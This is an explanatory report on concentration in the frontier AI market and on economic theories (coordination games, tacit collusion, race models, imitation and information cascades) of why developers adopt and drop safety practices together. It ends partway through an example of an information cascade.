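# Market concentration among frontier AI developers and the correlated adoption of safety and governance practices

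## The frontier AI market and the four explanations of correlated moves

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026 there are about five, all American companies or divisions of American companies. They compete hard for customers, yet they have tended to publish, tighten and loosen safety policies at about the same time. Correlated adoption means that several firms take up, change or drop a practice close together in time, whatever the cause. The cause matters to anyone who wants to rely on the practice. If four companies do something only because a fifth started it, they may stop if the fifth changes its mind.

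### Who the developers are, and why there are so few

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs (a division of Meta) 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million. The figures also don't measure model quality. Chinese companies and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind.

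The list is short partly because of how the costs are structured. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more request with it is very cheap. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each of them, while a company with 100 million has to recover only $10. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either choice makes it harder for the smaller one to compete. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier could serve it more cheaply than several, but three years later there are still several suppliers. Serving customers has also turned out to be expensive in total. Epoch AI estimates that it took up about half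 of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, so the advantage of size rests mainly on the other half, which goes into research and training.

The cost of computing power keeps most companies out of the frontier AI market. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use one xAI data centre and part of another, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A newcomer would also have to rent computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Two of the five also run frontier laboratories.

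Capital and talent are scarce as well. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend over $30 billion a year more than they take in, mostly on training, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*, so a rival needs investors who will tolerate losses on that scale. To recruit researchers, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them. Large firms also hire a start-up's founders and core engineers as a group and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that many of these "acqui-hires" fall outside the American rules that require companies to notify the government of a merger. A promising entrant can therefore lose its staff to an incumbent without any merger review. Data is the remaining input on Vipra and Korinek's list, and incumbents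 have a head start there too, because a company with a billion users learns from them what people ask for and where its models fail.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides well-known evidence on the other side. It trained its V3 model for about $5.4 million, against $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes this 63-fold difference to better model design rather than cheaper chips. But the cost of a training run is a poor guide to the cost of entering the market. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, not final runs. DeepSeek's success suggests that a clever company can follow the frontier for much less than it has so far cost to set it.

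### How concentrated the market is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give a score of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. The index squares shares to give large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The threshold in the previous guidelines, from 2010, was 2,500.

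The score depends heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI's chip estimates give each developer's share of the computing power that the five use. The market research firm Counterpoint Research published revenue shares in *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* and monthly user numbers in *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot April 2026* (2026). Du estimates shares of the market for inference, or running trained models for customers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu and Du computed their own indices. The other three in the table come from squaring the published figures and exclude small firms that the source groups together.

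| What is counted | Date | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by the five developers (Epoch AI) | December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | about 2,220 |
| Inference market, estimated shares (Du) | First quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |
| Revenue from language models (Counterpoint Research) | First quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, 31% | about 2,075 |
| Monthly users (Counterpoint Research) | April 2026 | Meta, 25% | about 1,630 |
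| Traffic on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | Largest provider, 19% | 1,149 |

Three of the five scores lie above the American line and two below it. Akimitsu cites the lowest to argue that the debate about AI monopolies has the wrong focus, because the supply of chips is far more concentrated than the supply of models. Akimitsu is right about chips, since one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. But the OpenRouter figure is weak support for the claim about models, because OpenRouter's data excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, while the Chinese companies that Counterpoint Research names earned under 12 percent of the world's revenue from language models.

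The higher scores also have limitations. The first row treats the five developers as the whole market, where even five firms of equal size would score 2,000. Measured against all the AI computing power operating worldwide, which Epoch AI puts at around 16 million H100-equivalents, the same five firms would contribute only about 325 points. Du had no transaction data and estimated shares from proxies. These put DeepSeek at 13 percent, whereas Counterpoint Research puts it at 0.2 percent of revenue. Du also describes the market as "moderately concentrated", which is correct only under the 2010 guidelines.

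Revenue is perhaps the best measure of the top of the market, because customers pay most for the best models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026. The consultancy Exponential View had estimated $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, and by August the total was nearing $200 billion. The two companies therefore take between half and three fifths of the industry's revenue, which is consistent with Counterpoint Research's figure of 60 percent for the first quarter. An analysis by the news site The Information gives a higher share of 89 percent, but it covers only 34 start-ups and so leaves out Google and Meta.

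None of this means that the companies have an easy time. A high HHI can go with fierce competition, and Akimitsu cites a warning by the economist Carl Shapiro that concentration by itself is not a reliable measure of market power. Du's own series makes a good illustration. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the price of a million tokens of input fell from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for one of Google's models in 2025, though the cheaper model was far better. Positions change quickly as well. Anthropic's revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 and reportedly at $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's stood at a little over $40 billion. (The comparison flatters Anthropic somewhat, since it books the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI books only its cut.)

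Du found no comparable steady fall in the prices of the most expensive models. Companies selling those models seem to compete more on what a model can do and how soon it is released. A safety test that delays a release by a month hurts a company most under this kind of competition, so each company has reason to watch whether its rivals run the test too.

### Frameworks, if-then commitments and voluntary commitments

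A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an example.

Frameworks often contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised stricter security and stricter controls on misuse if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Such commitments can produce correlated moves by themselves. If several companies have set similar thresholds and their models improve at a similar pace, the models will reach those thresholds within months of one another, and the companies will announce new safeguards at about the same time. Any copying would have happened earlier,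 when the companies wrote the thresholds.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House to test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. A safety framework is normally a voluntary commitment too, unless a law makes its contents compulsory.

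### Four explanations and the traces they leave

Three developers might announce, within six weeks of each other, that outside testers will examine every new model before its release. There are four basic explanations for this, and each should leave different evidence.

*Common shock.* An event gave every company the same reason to act. For example, a criminal may have used a released model to shut down a hospital's computers, and each developer's staff saw that their own model could have done it. The announcements should then cluster after the event, in no particular order, and each company would have acted even if the others had not. The details should also differ, because each company worked out its own response.

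*Imitation* means that the first company acted for its own reasons and the other two acted because it had. The followers adopt the practice after a lag and often borrow some of the leader's structure or vocabulary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects something like this to spread practices beyond the leading group, because frontier firms lead in capability, market share and resources, and what they adopt is therefore likely to become a benchmark for others.

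One explanation is outside pressure, in which a government, a large customer or a group of investors asked for the tests. If so, the demand should come before the announcements, and the announcements should resemble the demand more than they resemble one another. Companies that nobody asked should not change their practices.

*Agreement.* The three companies may have decided on the move together. The clearest evidence is a signed and dated joint document. Without one, identical terms that take effect on the same day would suggest an agreement.

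The four explanations imply different forecasts of how long a practice will last. A practice that began with a common shock should last as long as each company still believes in the danger. One that spread by imitation may not last if the leader abandons it. One adopted under pressure lasts while the pressure continues, and a change of government can end that pressure suddenly. One based on an agreement lasts while the parties keep to it, and if the agreement is purely voluntary, no one can enforce it in court when a party stops.

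In practice the four explanations are hard to tell apart, in large part because there are so few firms. If five companies act in random order, the same firm will go first in two consecutive episodes one time in five, and in three consecutive episodes one time in 25. An observer would therefore need several clear episodes to identify a leader, and the history of AI safety practices is only a few years long. A study of hospitals or banks could draw on hundreds of organisations and compare those that faced some demand with those that did not. Frontier developers seldom allow such a comparison, because they answer to the same federal government and their staff read the same news. Chinese developers could serve as a comparison group for American pressure, but they differ in so many other ways that the comparison would reveal little.

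Timing can also mislead. If one company needs two weeks to approve a new policy and another needs eight, the slower one will look like an imitator even when both are responding to the same shock. Companies may respond to pressure before it is public. If a company hears that a regulator is drafting a rule and moves first to get the credit, it will look like a leader acting on its own initiative.

The companies also have business ties that could spread practices through several channels at once. SpaceX rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and has invested in it, while Amazon supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. A security requirement from one cloud provider could therefore reach two or three developers in the same month, and an outsider who saw only their announcements might attribute them to imitation. Private contact is even harder to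 observe. Ball points out that developers who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, which gives them equal reason to use an intermediary and to put little in writing. The absence of a joint text is therefore weak evidence that they didn't talk.

Many cases will have more than one cause. The promises of July 2023 were a joint text, which points to agreement, but the White House had called the companies together, which is outside pressure. Similarly, an incident may lead one company to act, after which a second copies it and a senator demands the same of the rest. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask which companies would have acted without the others than to ask which explanation is true. The order of the announcements is seldom enough to answer that question. It also requires evidence of what each company knew and was already planning before the first announcement.

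## Economic theory: why a few rivals move together

Economists call a market strategically interdependent when each firm's best choice depends on what identifiable rivals do. A frontier AI developer has only about four close rivals, and how much a month of safety testing hurts its competitive position depends on what they release during that month. A wheat farmer doesn't need to know what any particular neighbour is planting, because thousands of others sell wheat and none of them can move the price alone.

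Interdependent firms move together only if their choices are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm does more of something, doing more of it becomes more attractive to the others. A month of testing is an example if a developer loses less by it when its rivals also test for a month. Some other safety spending has the opposite effect. If one developer publishes a good method for detecting dangerous behaviour, the others can use it and spend less on their own research. Most of the theory concerns practices like testing, which slow a company down.

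### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose two developers each choose between a strict testing policy and a loose one, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoff, in units that combine profit with whatever value it puts on avoiding a disaster. The other developer faces the same table.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 0 |
| Loose | 3 | 2 |

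If its rival is strict, a developer scores 4 by being strict and 3 by being loose. If its rival is loose, it scores 0 by being strict and 2 by being loose. So each developer does best by matching the other. Leaving aside random choices, the game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither developer gains by changing its policy alone. In one, both are strict, and in the other, both are loose. In either case, an outsider would see correlated policies, even though neither developer had communicated with or copied the other.

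A developer's choice of policy depends on the probability, p, that it expects its rival to be strict. The expected payoff is 4p from being strict and 3p + 2(1 − p) from being loose, so being strict is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. A developer that gives its rival even odds of being strict will therefore choose to be loose. If both developers reason this way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both were strict.

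A small shock can produce a large joint move in this game. Suppose an accident at a third company makes customers warier, so that looseness pays a developer 1 less whatever its rival does. The required probability drops from 2/3 to 1/3. A developer that gave even odds before the accident now switches to strictness, and it knows that its rival has read the same news. The accident and the developers' expectations of each other are enough to make both companies overhaul their policies in the same week, though an observer might look for a cause as large as the change, such as a secret deal.

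More rivals make the strict outcome harder to reach. Suppose that strictness benefits a developer only when every rival is strict, that the payoffs stay the same, and that the rivals decide independently. With two rivals, each must be strict with probability 0.82 for the chance that both are strict to be about 2/3. With four rivals, roughly what a frontier developer has today, each must be strict with probability 0.90, and with nine the required probability is 0.96. This is perhaps the simplest reason to think that a concentrated market makes joint restraint easier. But it depends on the assumption that every rival must be strict. If a developer cares only about its nearest competitor, joint restraint is no harder in a market of ten firms than in a market of two.

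### When looseness pays whatever the rival does

If the payoff for being loose alone rises from 3 to 5, each developer does better by being loose, whether its rival is strict (5 against 4) or loose (2 against 0). Both therefore choose to be loose and get 2 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the frontier laboratories after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development. The signatories wrote that no laboratory could risk slowing down by itself.

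*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a matrix of this form, then disputes the payoffs on the grounds that racing also increases the danger to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, the payoff of 5 is too high and the developers may be playing the first game.

Company leaders' public statements don't show which game the developers are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Their answers fit both games, because joint strictness is better than joint looseness in both (4 against 2). Telling the games apart would require knowing whether a developer that was certain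 of its rivals' restraint would also hold back or try to get ahead.

### Repeated play and detection

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, strictness can survive if the developers expect to meet again, as they do with each new generation of models. Suppose each developer stays strict until the other loosens, and then stays loose forever. Economists call this a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a developer puts on the next period relative to the present one. Staying strict is worth

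4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ)

and loosening now is worth 5 at once and 2 in every later period, or 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Staying strict is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. That doesn't sound demanding, since an ordinary company discounts next year's profits by perhaps a tenth. But δ also has to include the chance that there will be a next period worth competing in. A developer that expects the coming model to decide the whole contest has a discount factor close to zero, and then the threat of later retaliation is worthless.

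Economists worked out this logic mainly for price-fixing. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, consider n identical firms that hold the price up and share the profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market for one period, after which a price war wipes out everyone's profit. If the total profit per period is π, loyalty is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth π. So the cartel holds only if

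δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is about 0.67 for three firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each firm in a larger cartel has a smaller share of the market to protect and a larger share to take from the others. The formula probably overstates the problem for safety practices. A company that cuts its price can win every customer when all the products are the same, whereas a developer that skips some tests gains a few weeks' lead and perhaps some of its rivals' customers.

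Detection is likely to be the greater difficulty. If a firm that cheats earns extra profit for T periods before its rival reacts, the threshold for two firms is the T-th root of 1/2. It equals 0.5 when the reaction comes after one period and 0.84 when it comes after four. Random changes in demand make cheating harder to detect. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market in which each firm sees only its own sales, and sales sometimes collapse by chance. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has vanished. To deter cheating, the firms must start a price war in either case, so they sometimes punish each other when no one has cheated. If the chance of a collapse is above one half, they can't sustain the high price at all.

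Prices are usually easier to observe than safety work. If a developer releases a model after two weeks of testing, its rivals may not know whether it cut corners or bought better testing software. Unspoken cooperation should therefore hold up best for practices that competitors can check, such as publishing a safety framework or letting outsiders test a model before release, and worst for the number of hours staff spend looking for faults.

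Other features of the AI market have opposing effects on cooperation. High barriers to entry help rivals cooperate by keeping out newcomers who could break up the arrangement. Growth also helps, because it makes future profits large compared with today's. In the two-firm model, firms in a market that doubles every period can sustain cooperation with a discount factor of only 1/4. Innovation makes cooperation harder, because a firm that expects to leap ahead has less to lose from its rivals' retaliation. The frontier market has all three features, and nobody has the numbers needed to weigh them against one another using the theory.

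This kind of cooperation also blurs the line between imitation and agreement. Economists call it tacit collusion, though Ivaldi and colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" would be the better term from a legal point of view. The firms don't need to meet; each watches the others and expects them to respond. Two developers could hold each other to strict practices for years without any document that an outsider could find.

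### Who pays for a shared benefit

A good safety practice often benefits companies that did nothing to produce it, an effect that the games so far mostly leave out. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups sometimes provide collective goods voluntarily and that large groups seldom do. A collective good, in Olson's sense, is one that every member of a group can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it.

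Suppose a new test for dangerous capabilities costs $10 million to develop and, once published, saves the industry $40 million in accidents. A developer that receives 28 percent of the benefit gains $11.2 million, so it will pay for the test by itself. If ten companies share the benefit equally, each gains $4 million, and none will pay for the test alone. In Olson's terms, a group will provide the good if some member's share of the benefit is larger than the ratio of total cost to total benefit, which is one quarter in this example.

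Small groups still provide too little of a shared good. The company that pays stops spending when the next dollar brings it less than a dollar, even though that dollar might have brought the industry three. The member with the most to gain also carries most of the burden, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. This gives the largest developer a reason to lead that has little to do with prestige. It pays for a safety test, and the others adopt the test because it is free, so they appear to be imitating the leader. If the leader later stops maintaining the test, the others may have neither the staff nor the incentive to replace it.

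In a market, however, a company that gives its rivals a useful test also makes them stronger competitors. The $11.2 million gain could shrink or vanish if the test let a rival release its next model sooner.

### Self-regulation that forestalls a law

The threat of a law can also lead several firms to act at once. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that voluntarily cut pollution so that consumers won't lobby for a stricter law. The firms first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby, which takes money and time. The firms then produce and sell their goods under the resulting rules.

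The firms want to cut just enough to keep consumers from organising a campaign. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it costs consumers to organise. If it costs a great deal, consumers pose no threat and the firms do nothing. If it costs very little, the firms would have to make enormous cuts to prevent a campaign, so they may prefer to fight one. Voluntary cuts are most likely when the cost is between these extremes, and they are likely over a wider range of costs when firms can coordinate. The model therefore predicts that firms will make voluntary cuts when the threat of a law is credible and have less reason to when the threat fades.

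Maxwell and colleagues studied seventeen toxic chemicals whose release American law did not then restrict. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that releases were lower in states where membership was higher. Their analysis also allowed for the possibility that heavy pollution drives people to join such groups. But the federal government had begun to make companies publish their emissions in 1987, and companies may have reduced them because they were embarrassed or wanted to please their neighbours. The results are consistent with companies fearing regulation, but can't separate the effect of that fear from the effects of these other motives.

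In the model, voluntary cuts leave both firms and consumers better off than a political fight would have. Firms make the cuts only if doing so raises their profits, and consumers refrain from political action only if they prefer the result. But Maxwell and colleagues assume that the cuts are binding, for instance because firms have built them into their machinery. A developer can quickly rewrite a safety framework. If it does so after campaigners have disbanded, they have to bear the cost of organising again, and it no longer follows that both sides gain.

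In theory, companies also have a reason to join voluntary programmes together. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which even modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict environmental laws among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The last company to sign up may therefore do more to prevent a law than the first, so its competitors have good reason to press it to sign.

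### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

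A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter much more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is a higher chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

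s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers s, because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting e = 0.5 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
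|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | Its own capability | 19% | 44% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |
| 5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Its own capability | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is the fifth row, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gambles if the runner-up is close behind, and having more teams makes a close runner-up more likely.

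The danger also tends to rise as developers know more about capabilities. It is never greater when they know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Knowing everyone's is not always more dangerous than knowing only one's own, and it can be safer when skill and enmity both matter little.

The model has a single race with a single winner, and the teams choose their level of safety only once. Real developers release models every few months and can change their policies in response to one another. Several recent economic models include these features. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the most optimistic of them. In it, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed, slower speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety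 knowledge can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low, but when it is high, constant racing is no longer stable and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the rate of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Then racing is the only stable pattern of the two when the rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, keeping to the pace of safety research is the only one when it is above 1, and both are stable between those values.

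The middle range has the same structure as the strict-or-loose game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down. But against a rival determined to race, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, measured against its initial profits, so a difference of less than 2 percent is enough to keep the race going.

A firm can also support pacing with a grim trigger, a strategy of racing forever if the other firm departs from the agreed pace. In the middle range, this works only if the firms learn about each other's progress soon enough. The longer a developer can keep an advanced model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and beyond a certain delay the threat no longer deters it from racing.

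*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, whoever deploys first gains a large advantage, and players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a rival will deploy anyway, a careful player faces the same catastrophe as a careless one, so its size gives nobody a reason to wait. The two results differ because waiting does reduce the risk when a rival can see restraint and return it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and likewise looks for conditions under which self-interest would lead countries to a moratorium.

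*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the model doesn't confirm them. Gan also chose the intensity of competition that makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed.

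Gan's comparisons may be more useful than the absolute figures. In this model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, demanding a larger reduction in risk before it will accept a month's delay. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace by itself, the others slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

### Trust and the choice between outcomes

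Strict and loose outcomes may both be stable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five factors that make the strict outcome more likely. One is a firm's trust that others will cooperate. The other four are payoffs: a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

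In the strict-or-loose game, a developer needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would be strict before choosing to be strict itself. Changing any one of the four payoffs by a single unit in favor of strictness (from 4 to 5, from 0 to 1, from 3 to 2, or from 2 to 1) lowers that threshold to one-half. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the value of strictness, and liability for accidents lowers the reward for being loose. A close race raises that reward, because a small head start is then worth more. Askell and colleagues add that trust reinforces itself, since a company that shows more confidence in a rival gives the rival reason to return it, and that suspicion spreads in the same way.

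Their framework has only two choices, cooperate or defect. In practice, one developer may test for three weeks and another for five, and they may not have agreed how many weeks count as cooperation. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may also cut safety unintentionally, because it failed to see the consequences. A rival could easily mistake that for deliberate defection and retaliate.

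Models differ on whether more openness would help. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities generally raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that slow detection of a rival's progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A developer has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is close behind, but a reason to keep to an agreed pace if it learns that its rival is doing so. Rivals could learn both things from a published report on an unreleased model, and the effect would depend on which they took more seriously.

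*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm is unsure whether its rival is the sort that never stops. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both stable. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster detection can then do harm at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection becomes very fast.

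None of these models predicts which stable outcome a particular group of firms will reach. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that cartel theory identifies the possible equilibria but doesn't predict which will emerge. In the strict-or-loose game, the outcome depends on whether p is above or below 2/3, and p is a belief that the payoffs don't determine. That belief might come from a precedent, a minister's remark, or a clause in one company's safety framework about what it will do if rivals loosen theirs. In laboratory versions of such games, researchers set the payoffs and can watch people settle on an outcome. Nobody has measured the frontier developers' payoffs, and changing a single entry from 3 to 5 was enough to turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. The first game would be equally consistent with all five developers loosening their testing or all five staying strict.

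## Theories of imitation: learning from rivals, seeking legitimacy and sharing mistakes

In the strict-or-loose game, two developers can adopt the same policy without either copying the other, but firms often do copy each other. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts the many theories of imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, a firm copies another that seems to know more. In rivalry-based theories, it copies to keep level with a competitor or to soften the competition between them.

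### What each motive predicts

The two motives lead a firm to copy different companies. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999) works out the difference for soft-drink makers. A firm looking for information should follow larger firms, whose moves seem better informed. A firm worried about rivalry should follow firms of similar size and resources, because it could lose its competitive position to them. Asaba and Lieberman add that a common shock could also make firms launch similar products at about the same time, so the timing of launches alone isn't evidence for either motive.

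The distinction between imitating to learn and imitating out of rivalry is hard to apply to frontier developers, because the largest are also each other's closest rivals. If Google DeepMind adopted a safety test six weeks after OpenAI, either motive could explain it. DeepMind's prior knowledge of the test would be a better clue than the timing. If its own researchers had already tried the test and found it useless, DeepMind would have little reason to adopt it to learn from OpenAI, but it might still adopt it to compete, for instance if customers had begun to ask for it.

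Rivalry probably also spreads looser practices more readily than stricter ones. A company afraid of falling behind has a strong reason to copy a rival that cuts its testing to a week, but no reason to copy a rival's month of testing unless customers or officials reward the delay. The information motive has no such bias, because a developer can learn from a rival's behaviour that a danger is either worse or milder than it thought.

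Copying can also protect the people who make the decision. Asaba and Lieberman repeat the observation that companies seldom fire managers for a mistake that rivals also made, but blame them heavily if the rivals got it right. The economists Scharfstein and Stein built a model on this idea in 1990. Hsieh and Vermeulen (2014), in *The Structure of Competition*, use it to explain why a manager might follow competitors into a market despite private evidence that the market is poor. Similarly, for a head of safety who doubts that a popular test catches much, using it is the safer career choice, even if a different test would be better for the public.

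Hsieh and Vermeulen argue that a firm is more likely to follow its competitors if they also compete with one another, because it then sees them as a group it belongs to and watches them closely. Five frontier developers make ten pairs, and nearly all compete directly, so on this theory the pressure to conform should be strong. However, the theory is about entering new markets, where crowding may deter a newcomer. A safety test doesn't become less useful because four other companies run it.

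Ecological theory predicts that competition drives organisations apart, and Barnett, Xiao and Zhou contrast it with theories of imitation in *Competition or Imitation?*. For example, a developer might win hospitals and banks as customers by being stricter than its rivals, and would then prefer those rivals to stay less strict. Hsieh and Vermeulen report that studies of whether firms imitate their direct competitors have conflicting results. Posen, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Reconceptualizing imitation*, question the usual assumptions that imitation is easy, that weak firms do it and that uncertainty encourages it. The first assumption is especially doubtful for safety work, because any developer can copy the text of a rival's policy in an afternoon but may need a year to hire people who can carry it out.

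Balzano and Giachetti (2026), in *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective*, define imitation as a deliberate response to an identifiable rival. If a company adopts an industry standard without having a particular rival in mind, they call it diffusion. They also distinguish a firm that can't copy quickly from one that chooses to wait. A developer that publishes its framework three months after a rival might have needed those months to write it, or might have chosen to wait and see how the rival's framework was received.

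### How an information cascade begins

In an information cascade, each actor copies earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone receives a tip, the chance that A is better is 51 percent. Each person then gets a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A.

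The next person has a tip for B. It cancels out the tip that the person at A must have had, so the second person relies on the initial 51 percent chance that A is better and goes there too. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and reasons in the same way. Everybody ends up at A, although the 100 tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

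*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a version in which the probabilities are easy to calculate. In an adaptation to AI, five developers, A to E, decide in alphabetical order whether to adopt a new safety test. Before anyone tries it, the test is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each developer tries it privately and reaches a verdict that is right 70 percent of the time. It can see what earlier developers decided, but not their verdicts. If the evidence is balanced, it tosses a coin.

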